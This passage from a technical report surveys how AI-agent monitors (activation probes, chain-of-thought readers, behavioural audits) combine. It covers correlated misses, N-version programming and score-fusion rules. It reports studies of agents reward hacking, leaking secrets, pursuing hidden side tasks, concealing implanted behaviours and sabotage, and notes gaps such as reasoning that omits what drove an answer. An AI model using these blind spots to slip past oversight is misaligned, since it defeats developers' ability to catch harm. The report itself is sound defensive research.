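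### Where a probe's advantage comes from

Two other tests found that a probe and a text classifier did better together than apart. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) combined a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with classifiers built from separate language models. The test used about 7,000 exchanges in which testers had tried to get dangerous information about weapons, and every system was set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. The probe and a small classifier together let through the fewest harmful answers, clearly beating either one alone and also beating a pair of classifiers that needed more compute. The probe's ranking of the exchanges was less similar to the classifier's than the two classifiers' rankings were to each other, which may explain why the probe added more than a second classifier did.

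The researchers chose the weights for each pair on the same exchanges they used for the final comparison, which inflates every pair's results. But the probe and classifier did almost as well with equal weights, so the tuning probably accounts for little of their gain. The test covers people misusing a model, and its results may not carry over to agents that misbehave on their own.

*Grounding Probes* (2026) reported that blending a text detector with a probe improved detection of hallucinations, which are claims that the source material doesn't support. The blend reached an AUROC of .924, compared with .894 for the probe alone and .864 for the text detector alone. The probe's lead over the text detector was largest on summaries (.838 against .746), where the text detector was weakest.

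A probe usually differs from an off-the-shelf text monitor in two ways: it reads activations, and it has been trained on labelled examples of the failure it is meant to detect. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) separated the effects of these two differences. In each test episode, one AI agent held a secret that its operator had told it never to share, and a second agent asked for it repeatedly for up to 20 rounds. The probe read the first agent's activations just before each reply and predicted whether the reply would reveal the secret. With a threshold that flagged 5% of calls in harmless episodes, it caught 82% of the leaks by Qwen3-32B, an open model. A language model that read the transcript but had not been trained on the task caught 26% at a similar flag rate.

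Raghav also trained a simple classifier on word counts, using the same labelled calls as the probe. Its AUROC was .96, compared with .98 for the probe and .75 for the untrained language model. Most of the probe's apparent advantage therefore came from training on those labels. *When "Just Read the Chain of Thought" Fails* found the same pattern on five other monitoring tasks, such as spotting when a model is flattering its user. Methods trained on task data did well, and standard language-model monitors struggled. When a probe beats a prompted monitor, a developer can train a simple text classifier on the same labels to check how much of the advantage comes from the activations.

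Training doesn't always produce the monitor a developer wants. Raghav's probe also fired when the agent was about to make a permitted disclosure, so it had learned to predict disclosure more than rule-breaking. Because each episode contains many calls, stopping the agent at every alarm would have halted most of the harmless episodes. Adding a text monitor to check the probe's alarms didn't solve the problem.

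Even a probe that beats a trained text classifier may not need the activations from the original run. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four open models. Each model judged whether the writer of an online forum anecdote was in the wrong, after a user had hinted at an answer. The monitor had to predict whether the model would have answered differently without the hint, and the researchers got the true label by rerunning the model without it. The monitor was a small set of extra weights attached to the model and switched on only after the conversation had ended, so it could read the model's internal state but not change the answer.

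The researchers then trained the same kind of monitor on altered versions of each conversation. One version paraphrased the text. Another kept the wording but packed the whole conversation into a single message. A third added only an opening instruction that described the conversation as a replay. All the monitors had to predict what had happened in the original run. Their AUROCs were:

| What the monitor read | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma 4 12B | Gemma 4 31B |
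|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original conversation | .96 | .97 | .98 | .97 |
| Replay with an added instruction | .95 | .95 | .97 | .96 |
| Same text in one message | .95 | .96 | .97 | .96 |
| Paraphrase | .88 | .90 | .91 | .87 |

The original computations gave an AUROC .004 to .014 higher than the best altered version. For the smaller Gemma model, the interval for this advantage includes zero. In a second task, where an agent reviewed code containing an injected instruction, the advantage was about .01 for both models tested. The advantage was often larger on anecdotes where paraphrasing changed whether the hint mattered, though all the monitors did worse on these harder cases.

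Anyone who can run the transcript through the same model again can therefore recover much of what a probe reads, as the information ceiling implies. A developer could check old transcripts this way and lose little accuracy. *Grounding Probes* goes further, because its probe reads the activations of a separate model that didn't write the text. But Oldfield's team allowed only one-word answers and switched off the models' reasoning, so in a long agent task the original activations might hold more that a rerun would miss. All their trained monitors also used the monitored model's internals, so the comparison doesn't show how much a probe would add to a separate language model that reads the transcript.

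### Reasoning added to actions

A monitor that already sees an agent's actions is often also given the agent's reasoning. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitoring works better with the reasoning than with actions alone. It uses three kinds of test. In an intervention test, the researchers change something in the prompt, such as adding a hint, and the monitor has to tell whether the change affected the model's behaviour. The second kind concerns how the model reached its answer, and the third concerns whether the outcome has a particular property. Oldfield's team adapted their design from the intervention tests.

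Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Wrench*, measured the difference on reward hacking. They collected 3,632 runs in which agents built on Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 had passed a programming task's tests by cheating, and 2,352 runs in which they had solved the task properly. GPT-5.4 then rated how suspicious each run looked. The researchers gave it three versions of every cheating run:

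| What the judge read | AUROC | Detection at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and actions | .97 | 82% |
| Actions, with mentions of hacking edited out of the reasoning | .95 | 62% |
| Actions only | .92 | 44% |

Removing the reasoning lowered the AUROC by only .05 but nearly halved detection. The AUROC fell more for Gemini's runs (from .96 to .88) than for GPT-5.4's (from .98 to .95).

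The 38-point gap between the top and bottom rows probably overstates what the reasoning added. The researchers had told the agents to look for ways to cheat, and *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) notes that the judge could see this instruction in the full version. The judge could not see it in the edited version, but that version also lacked the most revealing sentences, so the reasoning probably added between 18 and 38 points. The harmless runs have the same average score in all three comparisons, so the judge appears to have scored them only once, with their reasoning intact. A monitor that reads only actions would see harmless runs without reasoning too, so it would need its own threshold.

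METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) found a gain within the same range. Its researchers gave agents a main task and a side task, then tested how well monitors could spot runs with a side task at a 5% false-alarm rate. When the agent was GPT-5, the monitors caught an average of 52% of the completed side tasks from its outputs alone and 80% when they could also read its reasoning. Reasoning made less difference for Claude Sonnet 4.5. That may be because the monitors already caught that model often without it or because they saw only summaries of its reasoning, and the test can't show which. The researchers call the results preliminary because they had only six main tasks and nine side tasks.

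*Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) found that reading an agent's reasoning helped monitors when the agent stated its side task there but left no evidence of it in its tool calls. But more text can also make a monitor worse. In *How does information access affect LLM monitors*, reading actions alone was never the best of the methods compared, but reading all the reasoning and actions was best in only one of eight pairings of monitor and test environment. An operator who adds a second monitor, rather than giving a single monitor a second source of evidence, can at least weigh the second monitor's score separately.

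### Behavioural checks as the added signal

Few tests start with other signals and then add a behavioural check. *Terminal Wrench*, for instance, has no version in which the judge reads only the reasoning, so it can't show how much the judge gains from also seeing the actions.

The closest test concerns audits of a model before release. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, and to deny it when asked. An investigator agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses about the behaviour, and the audit succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The researchers then gave the investigator one extra tool at a time.

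The best behavioural tool raised the investigator's success rate to 58.0%. It used a helper model to write many varied openings for the hidden-behaviour model to continue, then gave the investigator all the results. When the investigator had to write the openings itself, it did no better than with chat alone. Most of the gain came from models trained on documents describing their behaviour. The gain largely disappeared on models that had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing.

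Other tools made the investigator worse. Summaries from Petri, an automated auditor that holds test conversations with a model, lowered its average success rate to 30.9%. The summaries helped it recognise models that defer too much to users (41 of 64 runs, up from 17) but made it worse at recognising models with a hidden concern for animal welfare (37 of 64, down from 60). An operator could run one investigation with Petri and another without it, though this would cost more. A tool that altered the model's activations to make it more honest did worst, with a success rate of 22.3%.

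These losses are possible because the investigator is far from the ideal decision-maker in Good's theorem. Sheshadri's team found that it sometimes barely used a tool, couldn't separate useful output from noise, or saw the right evidence but failed to turn it into a guess. It could also write only 25,000 tokens, so using more of them on one tool left fewer for other questions. Several tools that produced good evidence when the researchers tested them separately barely helped the investigator.

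### From test sets to working pipelines

Gao's agents and the Llama model in the refusal test had between 3 and 7 billion parameters, and the models in Raghav's and Oldfield's tests had at most 32 billion, all small by 2026 standards. Larger models might represent harmful plans more clearly in their activations, or text monitors might read their transcripts better, so what each monitor adds to the others could grow or shrink. The Anthropic and *Terminal Wrench* results come from frontier models, but they cover misuse by people and cheating that the researchers had requested.

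In nearly all of these tests, the researchers also knew in advance what kind of failure to look for. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* points out that a developer has to decide which concepts to monitor and collect training data for each, and may overlook some risks. There is no particular reason to expect a probe trained on leaked secrets to recognise a sabotaged experiment. The AuditBench investigator didn't know which behaviour it was looking for, but the researchers had implanted it by narrow training. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that gains measured on implanted behaviours may not carry over to ones that arise naturally.

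The usual 5% false-alarm rate is also high for a system where harm is rare. In the running example, it would produce about 5,000 false alarms and catch at most 100 harmful cases. The drop in detection in *AgentDecept* between false-alarm rates of 2% and 1% suggests that detection rates measured at 5% could be much lower at a false-alarm rate that a developer could tolerate.

None of the tests that added a probe or reasoning measured whether it helped reviewers make better decisions. Gao lists the burden on reviewers and the consequences of wrongly blocking an agent among the things the study left out. The little evidence about people comes from studies of other questions. In *Research sabotage in ML codebases*, people working with a language model did slightly worse than the best model did alone. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, by Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues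 (2026), a person working with an automated auditor picked out all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic openly, and flagged neither of two harmless ones. But a test with five models provides little evidence about false alarms, and a reviewer might have caught such open saboteurs without the auditor's help.

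## When monitors miss the same cases

A second monitor reduces missed harm only if it catches harmful cases that the first one misses. Ten monitors that all miss the same cases are no safer than one, and they usually raise more false alarms. A joint miss is a harmful case that two or more monitors all fail to flag. The number of joint misses depends on how good each monitor is and how much their errors overlap.

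### Counting joint misses

If two monitors have miss rates q₁ and q₂, the share of harmful cases that both miss is:

joint misses = q₁q₂ + φ × √(q₁(1 − q₁)) × √(q₂(1 − q₂))

The first term is the share of harmful cases that both monitors would miss if their misses were independent. The second depends on φ (phi), the correlation between their misses on those cases. φ is positive when the monitors tend to miss the same cases and negative when each tends to catch what the other misses. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) applies the same formula to pairs of AI models that both accept a false statement.

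In the running example, the CoT monitor misses 30% of harmful tasks and the probe misses 60%:

| φ | Missed by both, out of 100 | New catches from the probe |
|---|---|---|
| −.80 | 0 | 30 |
| 0 | 18 | 12 |
| .25 | 24 | 6 |
| .50 | 29 | 1 |
| .53 | 30 | 0 |

A correlation of .5 is almost the highest possible here, though it sounds moderate. The probe misses twice as many tasks as the CoT monitor, so their misses can't match exactly. The correlation peaks at .53, when the probe misses every task that the CoT monitor misses. Gorbett's team therefore also reports each correlation as a fraction of the highest value that the two error rates allow.

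φ is different from the correlation between the monitors' scores in the semipartial formula, which covers harmless tasks too. Two good monitors will have correlated scores simply because both score harmful tasks higher. Only harmful cases can reveal φ, and developers rarely have many of them. With 100 harmful test cases and a true joint-miss rate of 18%, the count will often be off by four or more, so a developer could easily mistake a φ of .25 for independence.

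Monitors can miss the same cases even if different teams built them from different data, because some cases are hard for any monitor. Suppose 50 of the 100 harmful tasks are blatant and 50 are subtle. The CoT monitor misses 5 blatant tasks and 25 subtle ones, while the probe misses 20 and 40. If their misses are independent within each group, they both miss 2 blatant tasks and 20 subtle ones, for a total of 22. If their misses were independent across all 100 tasks, that total would be 18.

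### Programs that failed together

Software engineers tested the assumption of independence decades ago. In N-version programming, separate teams write their own versions of the same program, a computer runs them all, and the system uses the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, the combined system should be far more reliable than any one of them.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had 27 students at two universities each separately write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and the researchers then ran all 27 on a million more.

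Of the 27 programs, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If the failures had been independent, this would have happened on about 127 tests, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two tests, eight programs failed together.

The students had made some of the same mistakes. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one checked whether three points lay on a straight line but forgot one of the two possible arrangements. Using students from two universities didn't prevent this, since the shared faults involved programs from both.

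Coding agents show the same pattern. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with agents from five vendors, which wrote 69 versions in three programming languages. Shape of Code compares how often two or more versions failed on the same test with what independence would predict:

| Programs | Expected if independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
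| Students, Pascal | 127 | 1,255 |
| Agents, Pascal | 6 | 426 |
| Agents, Python | 57 | 424 |
| Agents, Rust | 6 | 424 |

Extra versions can still be worth having. Knight and Leveson conclude that a calculation that assumes versions fail independently may overstate the reliability of the combined system, but they leave open whether using multiple versions works. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* cites later research by Hatton, who argued that several versions can bring useful gains even when their failures are related.

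### How many monitors a panel is worth

Developers can summarise the overlap in a larger group with the effective number of independent monitors. If there are n monitors and every pair has an error correlation of ρ, then:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from the fact that averaging n independent readings divides the variance of their error by n. If the errors are correlated, averaging divides the variance only by the effective number. Five monitors with a correlation of .6 count as 5 / 3.4, or about 1.5, independent monitors. Ten count as about 1.6, and adding more can never raise the total above 1/ρ, or about 1.7. The formula is a guide for pipelines that average the monitors' scores or take a majority vote. If any single monitor can raise an alarm, the developer needs the joint-miss rate instead.

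*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the correlation between the errors of nine language models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation was .39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges.

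A majority vote of the nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, though fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, so a unanimous "safe" verdict from such a panel would be much weaker evidence than it appears.

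Some questions were ambiguous, so a shared error may have been a reasonable reading that most people rejected. But on the 179 questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones. On a different task with fixed right answers, they were equivalent to 2.0.

An extra judge could also make the panel worse. Removing one judge improved the majority vote in six of nine cases. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors were similar to those of two other judges, raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points. Each additional judge that shares a mistake makes it harder for the rest of the panel to outvote it.

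A majority vote can do worse than the best single model even when the models rarely all miss the same question. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one of 15 models, but a majority vote scored only 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

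### More capable models make more similar mistakes

Simple agreement is a poor measure of how similarly two models err, because accurate models agree whenever both are right. If two models are each 90% accurate and their errors are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure they call CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement):

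CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two independent models would agree if they had the same accuracies as the pair being compared. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than chance, and 1 means they agree completely. In a simple yes-or-no version, two 90%-accurate models would agree on 82% of questions by chance, so a pair that agrees on 91% would score (.91 − .82) / (1 − .82), or .5. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to each answer, and it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

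Goel's team applied CAPA to 130 models, comparing each one with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same trend. It also found that a Google model and a Writer model gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although the companies had announced no direct relationship between them.

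These results come from multiple-choice tests of older models, and reading agent transcripts is a different task. If the trend holds for that task, upgrading two monitors will lower each one's miss rate but make their remaining misses more alike. The pair will probably still improve, but by less than we would expect from their separate miss rates.

A monitor can also make some of the same mistakes as the model it monitors. Goel's team had nine language models judge other models' answers without seeing the correct ones. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test.

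### Five monitors reading the same reasoning

Duzan and Stickland (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, tested whether extra CoT monitors could catch the cases that one monitor missed. They asked seven models to make everyday choices, such as which airline to book, and then added a passing remark, for example that one airline had been criticised for its labour practices. The monitor knew about the remark and had to tell from the model's reasoning whether it had affected the choice. Duzan and Stickland call this setting implicit influence. In the explicit version, the user told the model to act on the remark and not to mention it.

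A second setting used hard multiple-choice questions. In the implicit version, the correct answers to the worked examples were all in the same position, which nudged the model towards that position. In the explicit version, the instructions stated the position.

The researchers ran five monitors on the cases in which the influence had worked: GPT-5 with three different prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Multiplying the five miss rates shows how many cases at least one monitor should have caught if their misses were independent:

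| Setting | Best single monitor | Any of five, if independent | Any of five, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday choice, implicit | 23% | 53% | 27% |
| Multiple choice, implicit | 20% | 63% | 21% |
| Everyday choice, explicit | 83% | over 99% | 88% |
| Multiple choice, explicit | 60% | 99% | 62% |

In the implicit cases, running all five monitors raised detection by 4 points over the best single monitor in the first setting and by 1 point in the second. Detection was much higher in the explicit cases because the models' reasoning often revealed the instruction, but the monitors still missed mostly the same cases.

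A person checked 80 cases that the main monitor had missed, drawn from all the settings in the study, and judged that the reasoning showed no influence in 76 of them, so another reader of the same text would probably have missed most of these too. Detection improved when the model had to write down more of its reasoning. In one variant, the model could connect the criticism to the airline only by tracing a chain of company ownership, and the main monitor's detection rate rose from 12% to 51%.

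These monitors knew exactly which influence to look for, an advantage a real monitor might lack. But most of the influences were fairly harmless, and a plan to cause serious damage might take more written reasoning, so the low detection rates may not carry over to such plans. Still, the test shows how little a developer can gain by adding more monitors that read the same text.

### Where shared misses come from

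Monitors that read the same reasoning may miss the same case because the reasoning leaves out what drove the answer or because the monitors misjudge what it says. *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of misjudgement, in which a model wrote that it had relied on a misleading hint and the monitor accepted this as reasonable. A better monitor could catch that mistake from the same text. If the reasoning leaves the hint out, the developer needs a monitor that looks at something other than the reasoning.

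Another likely cause is that language models learn from much of the same public text. They may pick up the same misconceptions, which monitors built on them would inherit. The studies of correlated errors are consistent with this explanation but don't separate it from other causes. Kohli found that errors were only slightly more similar within a model family than across families (.44 against .39), so the cause of the overlap extends well beyond a single developer.

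Monitors may also learn from the same labelled examples. Gorbett's team trained pairs of probes on separate halves of their data to see whether this would make their errors less similar. The correlation fell by 0.04 for one type of probe and stayed about the same for the other, and the rate of shared errors hardly changed. But the labels for both halves came from the same source. If the people who label transcripts never mark quiet data theft as harmful, every monitor trained on their labels may learn to ignore it, however the developer divides the examples.

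Finally, developers may have tested all their monitors on the same kinds of failure. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on 153,581 examples to detect known kinds of misbehaviour. The model improved mainly on similar misbehaviour, and not reliably on new kinds. Several monitors trained this way could do well on every available test and still all miss a new kind of failure.

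Testing can make the remaining errors more alike. About half of the faults in Knight and Leveson's experiment appeared in two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that ordinary debugging may catch the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. Similarly, monitor developers who fix every miss on a shared test set will be left with the misses outside it.

### Monitors that fail differently

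Diversifying monitors by using models from different developers may do little to reduce the cases they both miss. Gorbett's team used 15 open models to judge whether statements were true, from either the models' answers or probes on their activations. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from .36 to .26, but the share of false statements that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Some of the models that appeared only in cross-family pairs were less accurate, which hid part of the benefit, but even without those models the gain was at most about one percentage point.

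Replacing two text monitors with two probes doesn't make their errors independent either. After the researchers matched how often each method answered "true", pairs of probes jointly accepted 9.1% of false statements, and pairs of text monitors 13.3%. The probes did better because each was more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated as the text monitors' errors (.28 against .25).

Many developers combine a probe with a text monitor. Gorbett's team didn't test that pairing, and there are better reasons to expect its two monitors to make different errors. In the test by Cunningham and colleagues, a probe added more to a text classifier than a second classifier did. Oldfield and colleagues' monitors could usually tell from a model's internal state whether a hint had changed its answer, even though the model wrote no reasoning. Those monitors learned from labelled examples and were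 applied to much smaller models, so the result isn't directly comparable with Duzan and Stickland's. Still, it suggests that a probe could catch some influences that no CoT monitor would find in the text.

Behavioural checks have a similar advantage when they use separate evidence, such as a log of the files an agent opened. A language model that reads a summary of the log alongside the agent's reasoning is less independent, because it may be persuaded by that reasoning that opening a forbidden file was innocent.

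Differences between models can also be useful in training. Goel's team had small models label examples for larger ones to learn from. The larger models improved more on tasks where their errors had differed from the small models' errors, and this held after the researchers accounted for the gap in accuracy. People may also differ from one another more than models do. Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people would be equivalent to four to six independent judges on the sentence tasks, about twice as many as the nine models. The estimate treats the people as interchangeable and is based on judgments of everyday language, so it may not apply to reviewers of long technical transcripts.

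Diversity is worth less if it reduces accuracy. If φ is .25 in the running example, the two monitors jointly miss 24 harmful tasks. Replacing the probe with an equally good one whose misses are independent would cut this to 18. Improving the CoT monitor so that it misses 20% of harmful tasks instead of 30% would cut it to 17, even with φ still at .25. A developer with a limited budget should compare adding a new monitor with spending the same effort on improving an existing one.

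The developer also has to measure the overlap, since labels such as "different company" or "different method" predict it poorly. Among the pairs of probes that Gorbett's team tested, the share of false statements that both accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29%. The team could detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers by giving both models a statement and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If both models accept both statements, they have certainly shared an error. But the check misses the error if both accept only the false statement. An agent's transcript also has no obvious opposite, so developers will usually have to plant known cases and count how many both monitors miss.

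## How scores are combined and where the alarm threshold is set

A developer with two monitors needs a rule that turns their results into one decision. Depending on the rule, the same pair can raise 30 false alarms or nearly 4,000. Four rules are common: raise an alarm if either monitor fires, only if both fire, add up the scores, or use a cheap monitor to select which cases go to an expensive one.

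### Either or both

The two simplest rules take a yes or no from each monitor. If the monitors have detection rates d₁ and d₂ and false-alarm rates f₁ and f₂, and their errors are independent, then:

either fires: detection = 1 − (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂), false alarms = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)

both fire: detection = d₁d₂, false alarms = f₁f₂

In the running example, this gives:

| Rule | Harmful tasks caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
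|---|---|---|---|
| CoT monitor alone | 70 | 999 | 6.5% |
| Either fires | 82 | 3,966 | 2% |
| Both fire | 28 | 30 | 48% |

Each rule reduces one kind of error and increases the other. The "either" rule catches 12 more cases than the CoT monitor alone but raises 2,967 more false alarms. The "both" rule removes nearly all the false alarms but misses 42 cases that the CoT monitor catches alone. If the monitors tend to miss the same cases, the "either" rule will catch fewer than 82 and the "both" rule will catch more than 28.

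The "either" rule works badly when one monitor is noisy, because the pipeline takes on all of that monitor's false alarms. If one monitor can't detect some kind of harm, the "both" rule misses that harm even when the other monitor flags it. For example, if only one monitor sees the agent's tool calls, a forbidden login that shows up only in those calls raises no alarm under the "both" rule.

Daugman's *Combining Multiple Biometrics* shows that adding a weak test to a strong one can produce more errors than using the strong test alone. Suppose a strong identity test wrongly accepts 1 in 1,000 impostors and wrongly rejects 1 in 1,000 genuine people, while a weak test makes each mistake 1 time in 100. On 100,000 impostors and 100,000 genuine people, the strong test alone makes 200 mistakes. Accepting anyone who passes either test produces 1,099 wrong acceptances and 1 wrong rejection. Requiring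 people to pass both tests reverses those numbers, so each rule makes 1,100 mistakes in total.

The strong test wrongly rejects only 100 genuine people, so the weak test can correct at most 100 errors, and at its usual threshold it accepts about 1,000 impostors. Daugman concludes that the pair can outperform the strong test only if the operator shifts the weak test's threshold. But the example weights both kinds of mistake equally, and an operator who considers one missed harm worse than ten false alarms could still prefer the pair.

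### Comparing at the same number of alarms

The 12 extra catches under "either" don't by themselves show that the probe is worth adding, because the developer could also have caught more harm by lowering the CoT monitor's threshold. For a fair comparison, the developer would lower that threshold until the CoT monitor alone raises as many alarms as the pair, and then compare how much harm each catches.

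This requires the monitors' scores, since a yes or no can't show what a lower threshold would catch. Suppose that each monitor's scores follow bell curves with the same spread for harmful and harmless tasks. One number then describes each monitor: the gap between its average harmful and average harmless score, measured in standard deviations. The gap is about 2.85 for the CoT monitor and 1.63 for the probe, and at any threshold:

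detection rate = Φ(gap + Φ⁻¹(false-alarm rate))

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it. With the CoT monitor's threshold moved to match each rule, the catches are:

| False alarms | Both monitors | CoT monitor alone |
|---|---|---|
| 3,966 | 82 (either fires) | 86 |
| 30 | 28 (both fire) | 28 |

On these assumptions, the developer who added the probe under the "either" rule would have done better to lower the CoT monitor's threshold instead. The "both" rule does no better than raising that threshold. The "either" rule is slightly better than the CoT monitor alone if the developer raises both monitors' thresholds. With false-alarm rates of 0.9% for the CoT monitor and 0.1% for the probe, the pair catches 71 harmful tasks, one more than the CoT monitor alone, with the same 999 false alarms.

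Real scores may not follow the bell curves. If an agent's reasoning contains no trace of the harm, the CoT monitor may score the task as low as any harmless one, and lowering the threshold won't catch it until nearly every task raises an alarm. A probe that catches such tasks would then help far more than it would if the scores followed the bell curves.

*Studies of Biometric Fusion* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2006) compared eight rules for combining scores, using faces and fingerprints from about 187,000 people, with every rule set to accept 1 in 10,000 impostors. At that rate, the face systems alone recognised only 72% to 78% of genuine people, compared with 93% to 99.5% for the fingerprint systems. Adding the weaker face score to a single fingerprint still cut missed matches by 64% to 85%, while adding a second program that read the same fingerprint cut them by only 8% to 33%.

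The "either" rule ranked near the top in that comparison, and the "both" rule did poorly. Most of the benefit came from genuine people whom one system missed and the other recognised, and only the "either" rule accepts them. Daugman's rule failed because the weak test kept its old threshold, whereas Ulery's team reset the thresholds to fit one shared budget.

### Adding up the scores

A weighted sum takes both scores, multiplies each by a weight, and raises an alarm if the total passes a threshold:

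combined score = w₁ × (CoT score) + w₂ × (probe score)

A weighted sum of the two scores uses information that is lost when each monitor reports only yes or no. A task just below the CoT monitor's threshold can raise an alarm if the probe's score is very high, and a task just above it can fail to raise one if the probe's score is very low. With the bell curves above, the best weights are about .64 for the CoT monitor and .36 for the probe. The sum catches 83 harmful tasks with 999 false alarms. It catches 13 more than the CoT monitor alone and one more than the original "either" rule, while raising a quarter as many false alarms as that rule.

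The scores have to be on a common scale before they are combined. If the probe's scores run from −20 to 20 and the CoT monitor's from 0 to 1, a plain sum almost ignores the CoT monitor. Ulery's team found that adding raw scores rarely worked except when one fingerprint-matching program had scored two different fingers.

Even on a common scale, averaging can make a good signal worse. If two signals correlate a and b with harm and r with each other, their equal-weight average correlates with harm at:

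(a + b) / √(2(1 + r))

Suppose two signals correlate .50 and .30 with harm. If they correlate .10 with each other, their average correlates .80 / √2.2, or about .54, with harm, which beats the stronger signal. If they correlate .60 with each other, the average correlates only .80 / √3.2, or about .45, with harm, and the developer would do better to use the stronger signal alone. The break-even point is a correlation of .28 between the signals. Above that, averaging cancels too little error to make up for giving the weaker signal half the weight.

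### The likelihood ratio

In 1933 the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson worked out the best possible rule for any given false-alarm rate. For each combination of scores, it uses the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(these scores if harmful) / P(these scores if harmless)

The rule raises an alarm whenever the likelihood ratio exceeds a cutoff. The Neyman-Pearson lemma proves that no other rule with the same false-alarm rate catches more harm. Flagging any combination of scores catches some harm and causes some false alarms, and the likelihood ratio measures how many catches there are per false alarm. The operator should therefore flag the combinations with the highest ratios first and stop when false alarms reach the allowed rate.

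With yes-or-no monitors, the running example has only four combinations:

| Result | Share of harmful tasks | Share of harmless tasks | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both fire | 28% | 0.03% | 933 |
| CoT monitor only | 42% | 0.97% | 43 |
| Probe only | 12% | 2.97% | 4 |
| Neither | 18% | 96.03% | 0.19 |

The "both" rule flags only the top row, the CoT monitor alone flags the top two, and "either" flags the top three. Using the probe alone would waste some of the budget, because it flags the third row but skips the second. With yes-or-no results, the developer's main choice is therefore how far down the table to go. Finer scores split these rows into many smaller ones, which lets the weighted sum catch more. For the bell curves above, the best weighted sum and the likelihood-ratio rule flag the same tasks.

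When the monitors' errors are independent, their ratios multiply. An alarm from the CoT monitor has a ratio of 70% / 1%, or 70, and an alarm from the probe has a ratio of 40% / 3%, or about 13.3, which together give the 933 in the table. Multiplying overstates the evidence when monitors overlap. For example, running an identical CoT monitor twice would give 4,900, even though the second alarm adds no evidence.

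A developer also has to estimate the ratios from data. The estimates are poorest for high scores, because few harmless cases reach them, and a strict threshold relies most on those estimates. Ulery's team got the best results by modelling each score's distribution in detail and multiplying the ratios. Logistic regression, which uses labelled cases to learn how to weight the scores, usually did nearly as well with less work.

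### Simple weights when data are scarce

Fitting weights well takes more labelled examples of harm than most developers have. Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), argued that equal weights are often good enough and sometimes better than fitted ones. One of his examples used admission test scores, earlier grades and the selectivity of students' colleges to predict how professors at the University of Oregon would later rate 111 graduate students. Weights fitted on half the students produced predictions that correlated .38 with the ratings. When the three measures were put on a common scale and weighted equally, the correlation was .48.

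Fitted weights partly reflect chance patterns in the sample, a problem that equal weights avoid. According to Dawes, equal weights tend to predict new cases better when there are fewer than about 15 or 20 cases per predictor. For three monitors, that cutoff is 45 to 60 cases, but a developer should probably count only harmful cases, since even thousands of harmless transcripts provide little information about how harmful ones score.

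Weak signals can predict better together than alone under this approach. Dawes also describes 27 people who recorded how often they made love and how often they argued with their partners. Neither rate alone was a statistically significant predictor of how happy they said they were, but the rate of lovemaking minus the rate of arguments correlated .40 with their reported happiness.

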